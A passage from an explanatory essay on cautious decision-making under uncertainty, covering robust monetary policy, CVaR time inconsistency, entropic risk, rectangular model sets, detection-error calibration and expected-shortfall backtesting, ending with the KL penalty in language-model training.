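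A variation on Brainard's problem shows why. Suppose the bank knows k exactly but doesn't know how a miss will develop. A miss of m this year becomes (1 + ε)m next year, where ε has mean zero and variance s². Suppose also that changing the rate by r has a direct cost of 0.1r². The bank minimises

0.1r² + (1 + s²)(x − kr)².

With x = 2 and k = 0.5 as before, the best increase is 2.86 points when s = 0 and 3.03 points when s = 0.5. The uncertain number here multiplies the inflation that remains after the bank's move, so uncertainty raises the expected loss from restraint, whereas in Brainard's problem it multiplies the move itself and raises the expected loss from moving. If a bank is uncertain about both numbers, its best move could be larger or smaller than it would be under certainty.

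Barlevy reaches the same conclusion for worst-case objectives. He attributes the aggressive policies in the early robust papers to particular features of the economies they studied, and shows that worst-case reasoning also favours gradualism in a variant of Brainard's model. In the most extreme case, a bank cannot rule out that raising the rate will raise inflation. Any increase might then push inflation further from its target, so leaving the rate unchanged gives the best guarantee. But if the bank is sure only that k lies between 0.25 and 0.75, raising the rate by the full 4 points gives the best guarantee, and the bank acts as if it had no doubt. Worst-case reasoning can therefore be less gradual than Brainard's rule even in a model like his.

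In Laurence Ball's model, which Hansen and Sargent used to test robust rules, the main danger is that shocks persist. Ball assumed that shocks in different periods are independent, and the ordinary optimal rule handles brief disturbances well but is vulnerable to slow-moving ones. The imaginary opponent exploits this by making the shocks correlated over time. A central bank that suspects each shock will be followed by similar ones reacts to it more strongly.

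### Precautionary saving

The same fear of slow-moving errors makes households save. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* describes a 1999 model by Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini, in which a consumer with quadratic utility divides her income between consumption and investment. If she trusts her forecast of income, its variance does not affect how much she saves. Her marginal utility is linear in consumption, so a chance of good news offsets an equal chance of bad news.

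A consumer who distrusts her income forecast saves more because she plans for a lower average income. Suppose she earns 10 this year and expects 10 next year, with no interest and no impatience. If she trusts the forecast, she spends 10 in both years. If her worst-case model puts next year's average at 9, she spends 9.5 now and saves 0.5. Economists usually explain precautionary saving by curvature in marginal utility, but distrust can produce it even when marginal utility is linear.

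Errors about lasting changes in income harm the consumer most. Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini fitted the model to US data from 1970 to 1996 and found two components of income, one almost permanent and one that fades quickly. In a simplified version without consumption habits, QuantEcon calculates that consumption moves by 41% of the initial change in income after a shock to the lasting component and by 2% after a shock to the temporary one. A mistake about a temporary shock does her little harm because she saves nearly all of the change in income.

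An economist cannot measure this distrust from consumption and investment alone, because a distrustful consumer makes exactly the same choices as a trusting, more patient one if the distrust is small enough. The economist can use asset prices to tell the two apart, because the distrustful consumer demands a higher reward for bearing risk.

Distrust makes this consumer invest more. Investing protects her in this model because capital earns a known return while her income is in doubt, even though most people would not call it a retreat to safety. If she distrusted the return on capital instead, saving would expose her to the risk she fears, and she might save less.

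### What counts as safe

Caution protects a decision maker only relative to an option her model treats as safe, and doing nothing is not always such an option. At γ = 0.1, the person offered the opening gamble refused it because refusing paid a sure 1. Suppose that refusing instead leaves her with an existing position that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and −8 with probability 0.1. This position also has a mean of 1, but its certainty equivalent is 0.41, compared with 0.81 for the gamble. She now takes the gamble, and she would still take it at a higher γ, because the worst outcome of refusing is worse than the worst outcome of accepting.

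When interest rates are near zero, a central bank that raises them too late can raise them faster afterwards, but one that raises them too early may have little room to cut. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015) simulated US policy and found that the risk of returning to zero justified waiting two to three quarters longer before the first increase, provided the bank was ready to raise rates quickly once the danger receded. Waiting was cautious because it kept policy loose. In August 2014, with the euro area close to deflation, *The Economist* called patience "imprudent" and urged the European Central Bank to act, in a passage that Vitale quotes at the head of his paper. Both arguments rest on too little stimulus being the mistake that is harder to reverse, which was a reason for the Federal Reserve to leave its policy alone and for the European Central Bank to change its policy.

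Whether a risk-averse AI agent would take drastic action depends partly on how much it stands to lose by doing nothing. A designer who wants a cautious objective to produce restraint therefore has to check what the objective assumes will happen if the agent does nothing.

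## Why do cautious plans get abandoned halfway?

A cautious objective can rank one plan best today and another best later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. Suppose a fair coin toss pays 10 on heads. On tails, the player chooses between A, which pays 2 for sure, and B, which pays 0 or 6 with equal chance. She judges every prospect by its CVaR, the average payoff over the worst half of outcomes.

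| Plan for tails | CVaR before the toss | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 |

Before the toss she plans to take B, but if the coin lands tails she takes A, even though she has learned nothing new about B's odds. Before the toss, the tails branch makes up the whole of the worst half, so CVaR averages that whole branch and the spread of B does not matter. After tails, CVaR counts only the worst half of B's outcomes, which is the payoff of 0.

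Her plan also depends on the prize for heads, which she can no longer win by the time she has to choose. If heads paid 1 instead of 10, plan A would be worth 1 and plan B 0.5, so she would pick plan A and stick to it. Shapiro proposes in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* that an optimal decision should never depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Optimizing the CVaR of a total payoff violates this principle.

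A trader could profit from the reversal. If the player starts with plan A, she will pay 0.9 before the toss to exchange it for plan B, since 3 − 0.9 is more than 2. If the coin lands tails, she will pay another 1.9 to switch back to plan A. She ends up with 9.1 on heads or −0.8 on tails, whereas refusing both trades would have given her 10 or 2.

### Why exponential utility does not reverse

A player with exponential utility wants to make E[exp(−γ × payoff)] as small as possible. Before the toss, this is

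½ exp(−10γ) + ½ E[ exp(−γ × payoff after tails) ].

The first term is the same under both plans, so whichever option is better after tails is also better before the toss. At γ = 0.1, she prefers B at both points. She values it at 2.56 after tails, compared with a sure 2 from A, and at 5.60 before the toss, compared with 5.22 for A. At γ = 0.5, she prefers A at both points, by 2 to 1.29 after tails and by 3.35 to 2.65 before the toss. Her preference changes at the same γ, about 0.24, at both points.

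Discounting can bring the reversal back. Suppose γ is 0.25, the choice and its payoff come a year after the toss, and the discount factor is 0.9. Discounting to today makes the payoffs a tenth smaller, which has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.225, so she plans to take B. A year later, if she discounts to that date instead, her effective γ is 0.25 again and she takes A. Hansen and Sargent's recursive objective avoids this by applying the same γ in every period to the next period's value.

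### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Exponential utility is nearly the only objective of its kind that never reverses. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, study dynamic risk measures, which set a capital requirement at every date given what is known by then. Like coherent measures, these satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance, and a payoff of zero needs no capital. The theorem adds three conditions:

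- Law invariance: today's requirement depends only on the probability distribution of the payoff.
- Time consistency: today's requirement stays the same if one replaces the payoff by the certainty equivalent it will have at some later date.
- Relevance: any loss with a positive probability needs some capital.

A dynamic risk measure meets all three conditions if and only if it is entropic risk with a constant γ. The limiting cases are the mean, at γ = 0, and the worst case, at γ = ∞. γ can also be negative, which means risk-seeking, unless the measure has to be convex. The theorem assumes bounded payoffs and new, continuous randomness in every period. If the measure must also be coherent, only the mean and the worst case remain, so the expected shortfall in the Basel rules cannot be time-consistent.

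The proof starts from a small fair bet, such as winning or losing 1 on a coin toss, and the sure payment that makes it just acceptable. By law invariance and time consistency, the same payment makes the next toss just acceptable, whatever has happened so far. The decision maker is therefore indifferent between not playing and playing a series of these compensated tosses, stopping by any rule she likes, provided the series has a maximum length. With small enough bets and a well-chosen stopping rule, the final total can approximate any bounded gamble, so how she values tiny bets determines how she values all bounded gambles. For example, someone who meets the conditions and needs a payment of 0.05 to accept a toss for 1 has a γ of about 0.1. She must then value the gamble on 3 or −5 at 0.81.

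It also follows that the risks of independent payoffs add up. This is why the two independent loans in the earlier example had an entropic risk of 13.3, twice that of one loan. If a bank insisted on all these conditions, pooling independent risks would not lower their measured total.

Kupper and Schachermayer also show that without translation invariance, and under similar technical conditions, the consistent objectives are the certainty equivalents of all expected-utility maximisers, whatever the shape of their utility function. The drawback is that past gains and losses can now affect the choice, so the planner has to keep track of them. Someone who wants to use CVaR must instead cope with its reversals or change how she applies it.

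### Committing in advance

The player could bind herself to B before the toss, perhaps by signing a contract. If she foresees the reversal and cannot prevent it, she has to plan on A, which is worth 2 to her instead of 3, so the contract is worth up to 1. The drawback is that after tails she has to keep an option she now values at 0 while a sure 2 is available. The contract also needs to let her respond to real news. If she learns after tails that B will almost certainly pay 0, she should want to drop it for reasons unrelated to inconsistency.

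### Carrying extra state

A planner can also avoid the reversal by remembering something about the past. For payoffs, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is

CVaR = max over t of { t − (1/α) E[ max(t − payoff, 0) ] }.

Once the player fixes a target t, she only has to minimise her average shortfall below it, which is an ordinary expected-utility problem. In the example, t = 6 is one of the best values. After tails, A leaves her 4 short and B leaves her 3 short on average, so she still takes B. In a longer problem, she adds her running total to the state, and dynamic programming then gives an exact solution for each t.

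The extra state makes the computation larger, and she has to repeat it for many values of t. Her choice also still depends on outcomes that can no longer happen, which Shapiro objected to. For example, if heads pays 1 instead of 10, the best t falls from 6 to 1, and with that target she takes A after tails. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, make this criticism and add that almost any problem can be made "time consistent" by tailoring the later objectives to it. Calling an objective time-consistent therefore means little without specifying how the planner will judge her options at later dates.

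Instead of a target, the planner can keep track of a changing risk level α. A theorem by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler shows that α at each later point equals its original value times the factor by which nature has raised the probability of reaching that point. In the example, nature doubles the chance of tails from 0.5 to 1, so α rises from 0.5 to 1. The player becomes risk-neutral and sticks with B. Shapiro and Pichler describe such a planner as accepting more risk after good results and less after bad ones, but their formula implies the opposite, as in this example.

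The risk level is convenient to carry because it always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the size of the payoffs. In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues carried it in a dynamic programming method meant to find the best possible CVaR. About a decade later, Hau and colleagues proved that the method can give the wrong answer, as Feinberg and Ding recount in *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (2026).

The coin example shows the error if heads pays 4. Plans A and B then both have a CVaR of 2, and choosing between them at random does no better. But the method gives 2.5, which no plan achieves. In its calculation, nature chooses the probability of tails first, and the player then picks the better option. Nature minimizes the value by choosing 0.75, where both options give 2.5. In the true CVaR, the plan is fixed first and nature responds to it. Against A, nature makes tails certain. Against B, it leaves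 the probability of tails at 0.5 but makes the payoff of 0 certain if tails comes up. The value is 2 in both cases.

Feinberg and Ding give the same explanation for the gap, that nature may need to know the player's future decisions to produce the true worst case. They define a new objective equal to what the method calculates and give an algorithm for finding its best policy. The new objective is time-consistent, but it can give a lower risk than the CVaR of the total. A designer who needs the ordinary CVaR should therefore track the target and the running total instead.

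### Nesting one-step risk measures

Nesting applies the risk measure afresh at every step. Andrzej Ruszczyński developed this approach for Markov decision processes in 2010. With CVaR, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + CVaR_α of V(s′) ].

In the coin example, the player first works out that A is worth 2 after tails and B is worth 0. She then applies CVaR to the toss between 10 and 2, which gives 2. She plans to take A and does.

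Nested CVaR is not law invariant, meaning that its value can depend on when information arrives, even if the distribution of final payoffs stays the same. If the player committed to B and learned the final payoff all at once, she would face 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 or 6 with probability 0.25 each, which has a CVaR of 3. If she learns the result of the toss first, nested CVaR values the same distribution at 0. Shapiro and Pichler interpret a nested measure as the total price of insurance bought separately for each period. This is natural for a series of one-year policies, but the measure is not the average of any fixed share of final outcomes. Shapiro notes that it is generally hard to write explicitly.

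CVaR at level α is a worst-case average in which any outcome's probability can be multiplied by up to 1/α. Nested CVaR applies this at every step, so the probability of a path over T steps can be multiplied by up to (1/α)^T. At α = 0.05, this is a factor of 8,000 after three steps. Suppose a player can win 3 or lose 1 on each of ten fair tosses, and judges the game by the average of its worst half of outcomes. The CVaR of the total is 5.1, so she should play. But the nested CVaR is −10, the result of losing all ten tosses, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The gap grows with the number of steps, which is a particular concern when a designer treats each token of a language model's answer as a step.

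However, nesting is sometimes less cautious. Suppose a fair toss leads either to a sure 4 or to a gamble that pays 0 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. The worst half of the final payoffs averages 3. In the nested calculation, the worst half of the gamble averages 5, so the toss is between 4 and 5 and its value is 4. The payoff of 0 loses most of its influence because nested CVaR averages it with the 10s on its own branch rather than with the lower payoff of 4 on the other branch.

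Nesting can make planning very simple. Shapiro considers an investor whose returns are independent from one period to the next. Under a nested coherent measure, her best policy is to plan only one period ahead and invest the same proportions of her wealth however much she has. If she maximises the CVaR of her final wealth instead, her choices depend on how far her wealth is from a target set at the start.

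Even a nested objective can permit a plan that the planner will later want to change. Shapiro and Pichler give an example that amounts to a buyer who must buy between one and two units, at a price of either 1 or 4, and who cares only about the worst case. If she plans to buy one unit at the high price, her worst cost is 4, even if she plans to buy two units at the low price. That plan is optimal today, but the second unit is wasteful if the price turns out to be low. CVaR can have similar ties because it ignores improvements to good outcomes. Solving the problem backwards avoids the wasteful plans, and adding some weight on the mean makes them suboptimal.

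### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process, the designer gives nature a set of possible transition probabilities Q(s, a) for every state and action. Nature picks the worst of them at each step, and the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + min over q in Q(s, a) of Σ q(s′) × V(s′) ].

Nested CVaR is the case where Q(s, a) contains every model that raises no probability by more than a factor of 1/α.

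The robust Bellman equation assumes that nature's choice at one step places no limit on its choices at the others. A set of models with this property is called rectangular. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is unknown but lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and is the same on every toss. A player receives 1 if the first toss is heads and another 1 if the second is tails. The mean total is 1 whatever the chance of heads. But the equation lets nature choose 0.4 for the first toss and 0.6 for the second, which gives a mean of 0.8. The designer is then protecting the player against a coin whose chance of heads changes between tosses, even though she assumed it stays the same.

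### Does consistency require rectangular sets?

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, show that someone with maxmin preferences cannot both avoid this problem and remain fully consistent. They assume that at every date she has maxmin preferences and considers only what can still happen. Her preferences are then dynamically consistent if and only if her set of models is rectangular and she updates every model in it by Bayes' rule. The set is rectangular if it includes every combination of one model's probabilities for the next step with other models' probabilities for what follows.

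They also show a drawback of this, using a version of Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either blue or green. Suppose a person thinks that between 15 and 45 of the balls are blue. After a ball is drawn, she will first learn whether it is green, and then its colour. She compares a bet on "red or green" with a bet on "blue or green". The table gives the lowest chance of winning each bet over her set of models.

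| Bet | At the start | After "not green" | At the start, with a rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Blue or green | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

At the start she prefers betting on "blue or green" to betting on "red or green", because she knows that exactly 60 of the 90 balls would win. If she learns that the ball is not green, she prefers to bet on red. If she learns that it is green, both bets win. What she learns can therefore reverse her initial preference but never strengthen it. Enlarging her set of models just enough to make it rectangular removes the reversal, but only because she then prefers "red or green" from the start. The larger set includes a model in which the chance of red is 0.56, although she knows it is one third.

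Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings, but they think it is natural in most of macroeconomics and finance, where people usually form beliefs one step ahead. They also distinguish the models a person considers possible from the set of models that describes her choices, which may be larger because it reflects how she reasons backwards from the future.

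Their dispute with Hansen, Sargent and co-authors concerns constraint preferences, which allow every model within a fixed KL budget of the baseline. This set of models is not rectangular, and Epstein and Schneider suggest enlarging it until it is, which can make it far too large. For example, the gamble on 3 or −5 is worth 0.14 with a KL budget of 0.067. Suppose that before the gamble the player sees one of 100 equally likely, irrelevant signals. A model that makes a loss almost certain after one particular signal, and changes nothing else, has a KL divergence of only 0.016 because that signal is so rare. The budget therefore allows such a model for each signal. The rectangular set must also allow their combination, in which a loss is almost certain after every signal, and the value of the gamble falls to about −5. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*,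 likewise warn that the enlargement can make the decision problem degenerate when the decision maker is worried about misspecification.

Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, keep the original set and add nature's remaining KL budget to the state. At each step, nature uses part of the budget to distort the next event and divides the rest among the events that may follow. It cannot recover what it assigned to events that did not happen. Without this rule, nature could use the whole budget again at every date, and the player would reverse earlier plans. In their solution, the Lagrange multiplier on the KL constraint stays constant as nature uses up the budget, so the player can use multiplier preferences with a fixed γ and does not need to track the budget. Hansen and colleagues call the resulting decision rules "dynamically consistent in a useful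 sense".

The two sides mean different things by consistency. In Hansen and colleagues' approach, the player never wants to abandon the plan she chose, but her later preferences depend on that plan because it determines how nature divided its budget. Epstein and Schneider require that she never reverse her ranking of any two plans, including plans she did not choose. Hansen and colleagues' weaker requirement is enough for an engineer or central bank that solves one problem and follows the solution. It is less reassuring for someone who will later face options outside the original problem.

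Multiplier preferences avoid the dilemma because they are not maxmin preferences, so Epstein and Schneider's theorem does not apply to them. They are consistent in the stronger sense without a rectangular set, for the same reason that entropic risk is. Other alternatives to maxmin may not avoid the dilemma. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, study a decision maker who averages over her models but gives extra weight to those in which she does badly. They find that she too needs a condition much like rectangularity to be consistent while ignoring what can no longer happen.

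## How much caution is right, and how sensitive is the answer?

At γ = 0.05, the opening gamble between 3 and −5 beats a sure payoff of 1. If every payoff is multiplied by ten and γ stays the same, the gamble's certainty equivalent is −19.2, far below the sure 10. The preference reverses even if the payoffs have only been converted from dollars to dimes. γ is measured per unit of payoff, so the conversion should also have changed it from 0.05 per dollar to 0.005 per dime.

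Whether a γ of 0.05 is cautious therefore depends on the units of the payoff. A better measure of caution is γ times the standard deviation of the payoff, which is 0.16 for the original gamble and 1.6 for the larger one. Reward-model scores have no natural unit, so a γ that suits one reward model may be badly wrong for another.

### Rescaling for investors

Economists usually assume that rich and poor investors treat proportional risks alike. They describe this attitude by a coefficient of relative risk aversion, R, which has no units. Robert Merton showed in 1969 that such an investor should hold a fixed share of her wealth in stocks:

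share = premium / (R × σ²),

where the premium is the expected return on stocks above the safe rate and σ is the standard deviation of the return. With a premium of 5%, a σ of 20% and R = 2, the share is 62.5%.

The result no longer holds if this investor has multiplier preferences with a fixed γ. When R is above 1, losing a tenth of her wealth reduces her utility by less the richer she is, while the penalty per unit of KL divergence stays the same. The worst-case distortion of her model therefore shrinks as she gets richer, so she distrusts the stock market less even though she has learned nothing about it.

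In *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, Maenhout (2004) removed this effect by making γ inversely proportional to the investor's value function, the utility she expects from her wealth. The share becomes premium / ((R + λ) × σ²), where λ is a unitless measure of her distrust of the model. At λ = 3, the investor above holds 25% in stocks, as if she trusted her model but expected a premium of only 2%. Maenhout found that robustness sharply reduces the demand for stocks, and that reasonable parameters produce a premium of 4% to 6%.

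Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, objected to an earlier version of this rescaling. Multiplier preferences are tied to maxmin theory only through their match with constraint preferences, which requires a constant γ. Pathak argues that once γ varies with the value function, nobody has shown how these preferences relate to robustness, since the investor acts as if her risk aversion were R + λ.

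Pathak would instead limit the KL divergence at each instant, which keeps the link to maxmin. The investor then subtracts a fixed amount from the premium. If that amount is 3 percentage points, she agrees with Maenhout's investor when the premium is 5% but not at other premiums.

| Expected premium | Share in stocks, no distrust | Maenhout's rule, λ = 3 | Pathak's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37.5% | 15% | 0% |
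| 5% | 62.5% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 125% | 50% | 87.5% |

Pathak is right that the rescaling changes the theory as well as the units. But it still produces an explicit worst-case model, and an economist can ask whether that model is believable. Here, the average return in that model is 0.15 standard deviations a year below the baseline.

### Detection error probabilities

Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors choose γ so that the available data could not reliably rule out the worst-case model. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, sets out the procedure:

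1. Pick a value of γ and work out the worst-case model it implies.
2. Simulate many data sets from the baseline, each as long as the real record, and count how often the worst-case model fits better.
3. Simulate as many from the worst-case model, and count how often the baseline fits better.
4. Average the two error rates to get the detection error probability.
5. Repeat with other values of γ until this probability reaches a chosen level, often 10% or 20%.

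A probability of 50% means that the two models are identical and the test does no better than chance, while a probability near zero means that the worst case would almost certainly be detectable from the data.

For a Gaussian payoff with standard deviation σ, the worst-case mean is γσ standard deviations below the baseline. With n observations the detection error probability is

Φ( −γσ√n / 2 ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, it is 31% with 25 observations, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400. Since γ enters only through γσ, switching from dollars to dimes changes γ but leaves the error rate alone.

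In the opening gamble, the player's choice depends on how many plays she has seen. Suppose she wants an error rate of about 20%. After 100 plays, γ is about 0.05 and the worst-case chance of loss is 0.27, so she accepts. After only 25 plays, γ is about 0.1 and the worst-case chance of loss is 0.36, so she refuses. If she kept γ = 0.05 when the payoffs grew tenfold, the worst-case chance of loss would be 0.93, but five plays would be enough to tell that worst-case model from the baseline 98% of the time.

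### Doubt and the stock market

Economists have mostly applied the method to the equity premium puzzle. Stocks have paid much more than safe assets, and ordinary risk aversion explains little of the gap. In US data, the extra return is about 0.25 per quarter for each unit of standard deviation. If investors distrust their model, the part of this reward due to that distrust equals the worst-case shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations.

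*A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) calculates how detectable such shifts would be in 200 quarters of data. The error rate is 20% for a shift of 0.12 (about half the observed reward), 7.9% for a shift of 0.2, and 0.2% for a shift of 0.4. A quite different model of income and saving gives similar figures, with an error rate of 18.5% for a shift of 0.12. The paper concludes that plausible distrust can account for a substantial fraction of the equity premium but not all of it.

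Anderson and colleagues also drew a practical distinction between distrusting a model and disliking risk. Someone who dislikes risk should presumably keep the same γ across environments, but someone who distrusts her model should reset γ for each one, because the same value can imply an undetectable worst case in one economy and an obvious one in another.

*Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009) compares two models of US consumption, one in which each shock is permanent and one in which consumption drifts back to a fixed trend. To match the observed reward for risk, relative risk aversion must be about 50 in the first model and 250 in the second. The economist Robert Lucas had objected that nobody finds values of 50 or 100 in people's choices of insurance deductibles or in the wages of risky jobs.

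If the investor has logarithmic utility and distrusts her model, these values correspond to γ = 0.245 and γ = 1.245. With 235 quarters of data, Okubo calculates error rates of 3.0% and 2.8%. The two coefficients differ by a factor of five but represent almost the same amount of doubt, which is the best evidence that the error rate is a more sensible scale than γ.

Under the reinterpretation, investors would also value removing doubt about the model far more than removing risk. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, a reworking of the paper, sets the error rate at 10% and assumes permanent shocks. Removing all risk from consumption would then be worth 0.25% of consumption, and removing doubt about the model 8.7%.

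Barillas and colleagues write that plausible error rates bring the predicted reward close to the observed one, but an error rate of 3% is not very plausible. In the model with permanent shocks, it corresponds to a feared average growth rate 3.8 standard errors below the estimate, which most econometricians would reject. At 10%, the feared growth rate is 2.6 standard errors below the estimate, and the model explains about two thirds of the reward. At 20%, it explains a little under half, which fits Anderson and colleagues' earlier, more modest conclusion.

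### What the error rate leaves open

The method replaces one free parameter with another. In QuantEcon's figures for permanent shocks, error rates of 20%, 5% and 1% are equivalent to relative risk aversion of 23, 44 and 62, respectively. The theory doesn't determine which error rate to use, although people can at least debate an error rate without first agreeing on units.

Policies with the same error rate can also differ in how much their caution raises loss when the baseline model is correct. *Methods for Robust Control* (Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström, 2006) sets the error rate at 20% for two versions of a central bank, one that sees the current shocks before setting policy and one that does not. Nature's penalty was 33.3 in the first version and 20.9 in the second. If the bank's model was right, robust policy raised its loss by 49% in the first version and by only 2.1% in the second.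 A designer who reports an error rate should therefore also report this increase in loss.

The calibration also applies to only one problem at a time, because the worst case depends on the decision maker's objective. In *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (Balter, Maenhout and Xing, 2023), an investor with R above 1 fears that returns persist, one with R below 1 fears that they reverse, and one with R = 1 is unaffected. Investors with the same data can therefore have different models to test.

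Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object that past data cannot guarantee robust decisions in the future, particularly when the baseline was fitted to the same data. They fix the set of models before looking at the decision. The designer chooses acceptable rates for wrongly rejecting the baseline and for missing the alternative, and a horizon of n periods over which she expects no structural break. At the conventional rates of 5% and 20%, she has to allow constant shifts of up to 2.49/√n standard deviations, which is 0.25 for 100 periods and 0.50 for 25. The horizon is a judgement about the future, so it need not match the length of the past data.

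Their change helps with the method's worst limitation, which is that a detection test covers only the conditions the data came from. Suppose all 100 recorded plays of the gamble took place by day, and the player now has to play at night. A model with a 0.2 chance of loss by day and 0.99 at night fits the record exactly as well as the baseline. Its detection error probability is 50% and would stay there after a million more daytime plays. If the player calibrates γ as though day and night were the same, she protects herself only against a chance of loss of up to 0.27. Collecting more daytime data would even lower her γ and make her bolder at night. She has to use what she knows about the game to judge how far night might differ from day.

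### Measuring the tail

Banks avoid the problem of units because CVaR doubles when every loss doubles. But CVaR averages only the worst share α of outcomes, where there is the least data. At the Basel level of 97.5%, a year of 250 trading days leaves about six losses to average.

In 2010, Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo found that subadditivity and robustness conflict for a broad class of risk measures estimated directly from past losses. They called an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution of the data can produce only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. VaR is generally robust but can penalise diversification, while expected shortfall rewards diversification but is not robust.

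Suppose a bank has 1,000 daily losses, of which the worst 25 average $3 million. If the largest was $5 million and a clerk records it as $105 million, the expected shortfall, which is the average of those 25 losses, jumps from $3 million to $7 million. The 99% VaR, which is roughly the tenth-largest loss, does not change. Averaging only the losses between two cutoffs, and ignoring the most extreme, restores robustness but gives up subadditivity.

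This objection to expected shortfall is weaker than it sounds. The ordinary average fails the same test, and few people would give it up. If the $105 million loss was real, a regulator would want the capital requirement to reflect it. Volker Krätschmer, Alexander Schied and Henryk Zähle argued in 2014 that robustness is a matter of degree, and that sorting measures into robust and non-robust hides this. Still, the example shows how much a capital requirement can depend on one data point.

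Changing the model can matter as much as changing the data. Jón Daníelsson and co-authors found in 2016 that common risk models give similar forecasts in calm markets but diverge in crises. For example, suppose daily returns have had a standard deviation of 1% for years, and then the market moves by 4% a day for ten days. A model that weights the last 1,000 days equally estimates a standard deviation of 1.07%. A model that gives each day 6% less weight than the next, a common choice, estimates 2.81%. Assuming normal returns, the 99% VaRs are 2.5% and 6.5%. The two estimates were the same two weeks earlier, so a long calm record would not have revealed the difference between the models.

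### Checking a forecast of expected shortfall

Scoring each model's forecasts against what happened can settle such disagreements about the mean, because the true mean has the lowest expected squared error. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule makes the true value the unique best forecast. VaR is elicitable under mild conditions, but Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall is not.

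The average loss in the worst half of cases can be higher when a forecaster cannot tell which kind of day is coming than it is for either kind of day alone. Suppose the loss is always 2 on quiet days, and on wild days it is 4 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. The average over the worst half is then 2 for each kind of day. If both kinds are equally likely and the forecaster cannot tell which is coming, the worst half consists of losses of 4 with probability 0.125 and losses of 2 with probability 0.375, so the average is 2.5.

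A scoring rule that always gives the correct forecast the best expected score must score a forecast of 2 better than one of 2.5 on both quiet and wild days. A forecast's expected score on a mixed day is the average of its expected scores on quiet and wild days, so 2 must also score better on mixed days. But the correct forecast for a mixed day is 2.5, so no such rule exists.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a way round this in 2016 by proving that VaR and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair. For a VaR forecast t, a positive expected-shortfall forecast e and an actual loss x, one suitable score is

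[ t + max(x − t, 0)/α ] / e + log e,

where lower is better. The bracket is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise to compute CVaR. Its mean is lowest when t is the true VaR, where it equals the expected shortfall, and the rest of the score is then lowest when e equals that mean. On the mixed days, with the correct VaR of 2, a forecast of 2.5 scores 1.92 on average and a forecast of 2 scores 1.94.

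Gneiting's result means that a bank cannot rank two models by their expected-shortfall forecasts alone. The bank can still test whether its own forecasts were too low, so some bankers went too far in concluding that nobody can backtest expected shortfall.

A valid test is also not enough if data are scarce. The Basel rules set capital by expected shortfall but still check models by counting the days on which losses exceed the 99% VaR, and a bank with up to four such days in 250 faces no penalty. A correct model exceeds this limit 11% of the time, and a model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be stays within the limit 44% of the time, for an average error rate of 27%. By Hansen and Sargent's standard, a bank with one year of data should therefore still worry that its model is this wrong.

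### Setting γ, a KL budget or a tail share wrongly

The table uses the opening gamble to compare the effects of setting each parameter badly. It starts from the value at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as the sure payoff of 1, then makes the setting two or ten times as cautious by raising γ or the KL budget η, or by lowering α.

| Parameter | Break-even value | Gamble's value if twice as cautious | If ten times as cautious | At the break-even value, with payoffs ten times larger |
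|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.07 | 0.53 | −2.72 | −27.2 |
| KL budget η | 0.0074 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 10 |
| Tail share α | 0.8 | −1 | −5 | 10 |

For this gamble, a mistake in setting the KL budget η matters least. The last column shows a weakness that only γ has, since the sure payoff there is also 10 and the other two parameters still break even. If α is too small, the decision maker ignores everything except the worst outcome. The break-even η looks small only because it is a budget for a single play.

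The ranking changes when a disaster is possible. Suppose someone faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 1. At the break-even values above, she would pay up to 1.25 to remove this risk under CVaR, 6.9 under the KL budget, and 901 under exponential utility. In the linear regulator, where losses have no upper limit, the cost becomes infinite if γ is too high.

Paying 1.25 to avoid the loss of 1,000 is probably too little if that loss would ruin her, but paying 901 is far too much if the loss is only a guess in the far tail of her model. A record of 100 plays would not help her decide, because nine times in ten it would contain no such loss.

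## What kind of caution does a KL penalty give a language model?

The KL penalty in language-model training resembles the one in multiplier preferences, but it restrains a different party. In multiplier preferences, the penalty restrains an imagined adversary, called nature, that shifts the probabilities against the decision maker, and each unit of KL divergence has weight 1/γ. In training, it restrains the developer, who shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores, and each unit has weight β. Because the developer shifts probability towards higher scores, the training objective is risk-seeking. The penalty still limits how far the model can move, but how much protection that gives depends on the reward model's errors on answers that the reference model rarely produces.

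### The best policy and its value

For a given prompt, the developer chooses the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let Z = E_ref[exp(r/β)], the mean over the reference model's answers, and define a tilted policy

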